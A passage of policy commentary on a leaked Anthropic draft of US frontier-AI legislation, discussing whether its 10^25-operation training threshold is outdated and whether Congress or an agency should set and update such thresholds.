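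It can be sensible for a statute to leave numerical thresholds to an agency, which could update them every year, whereas Congress might not return to them for a decade. The leaked draft counted a model as "frontier" if its training took 10²⁵ operations. A critic quoted by Hot Air calls this figure stale, because today's frontier models use around 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The lower figure could cover much smaller developers, although Amodei says he wants rules mainly for frontier companies.

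Congress could give the agency a clear purpose, a deadline for its first thresholds and a default that applies until it sets them. Without a default, a lab could keep releasing models while the agency consulted on definitions. Bullock found that the FRONTIER Act gives officials strong powers to write rules, while Anthropic's draft bill gave them almost none. Under the draft, Congress would therefore probably have had to update even a threshold that everyone agreed was out of date.
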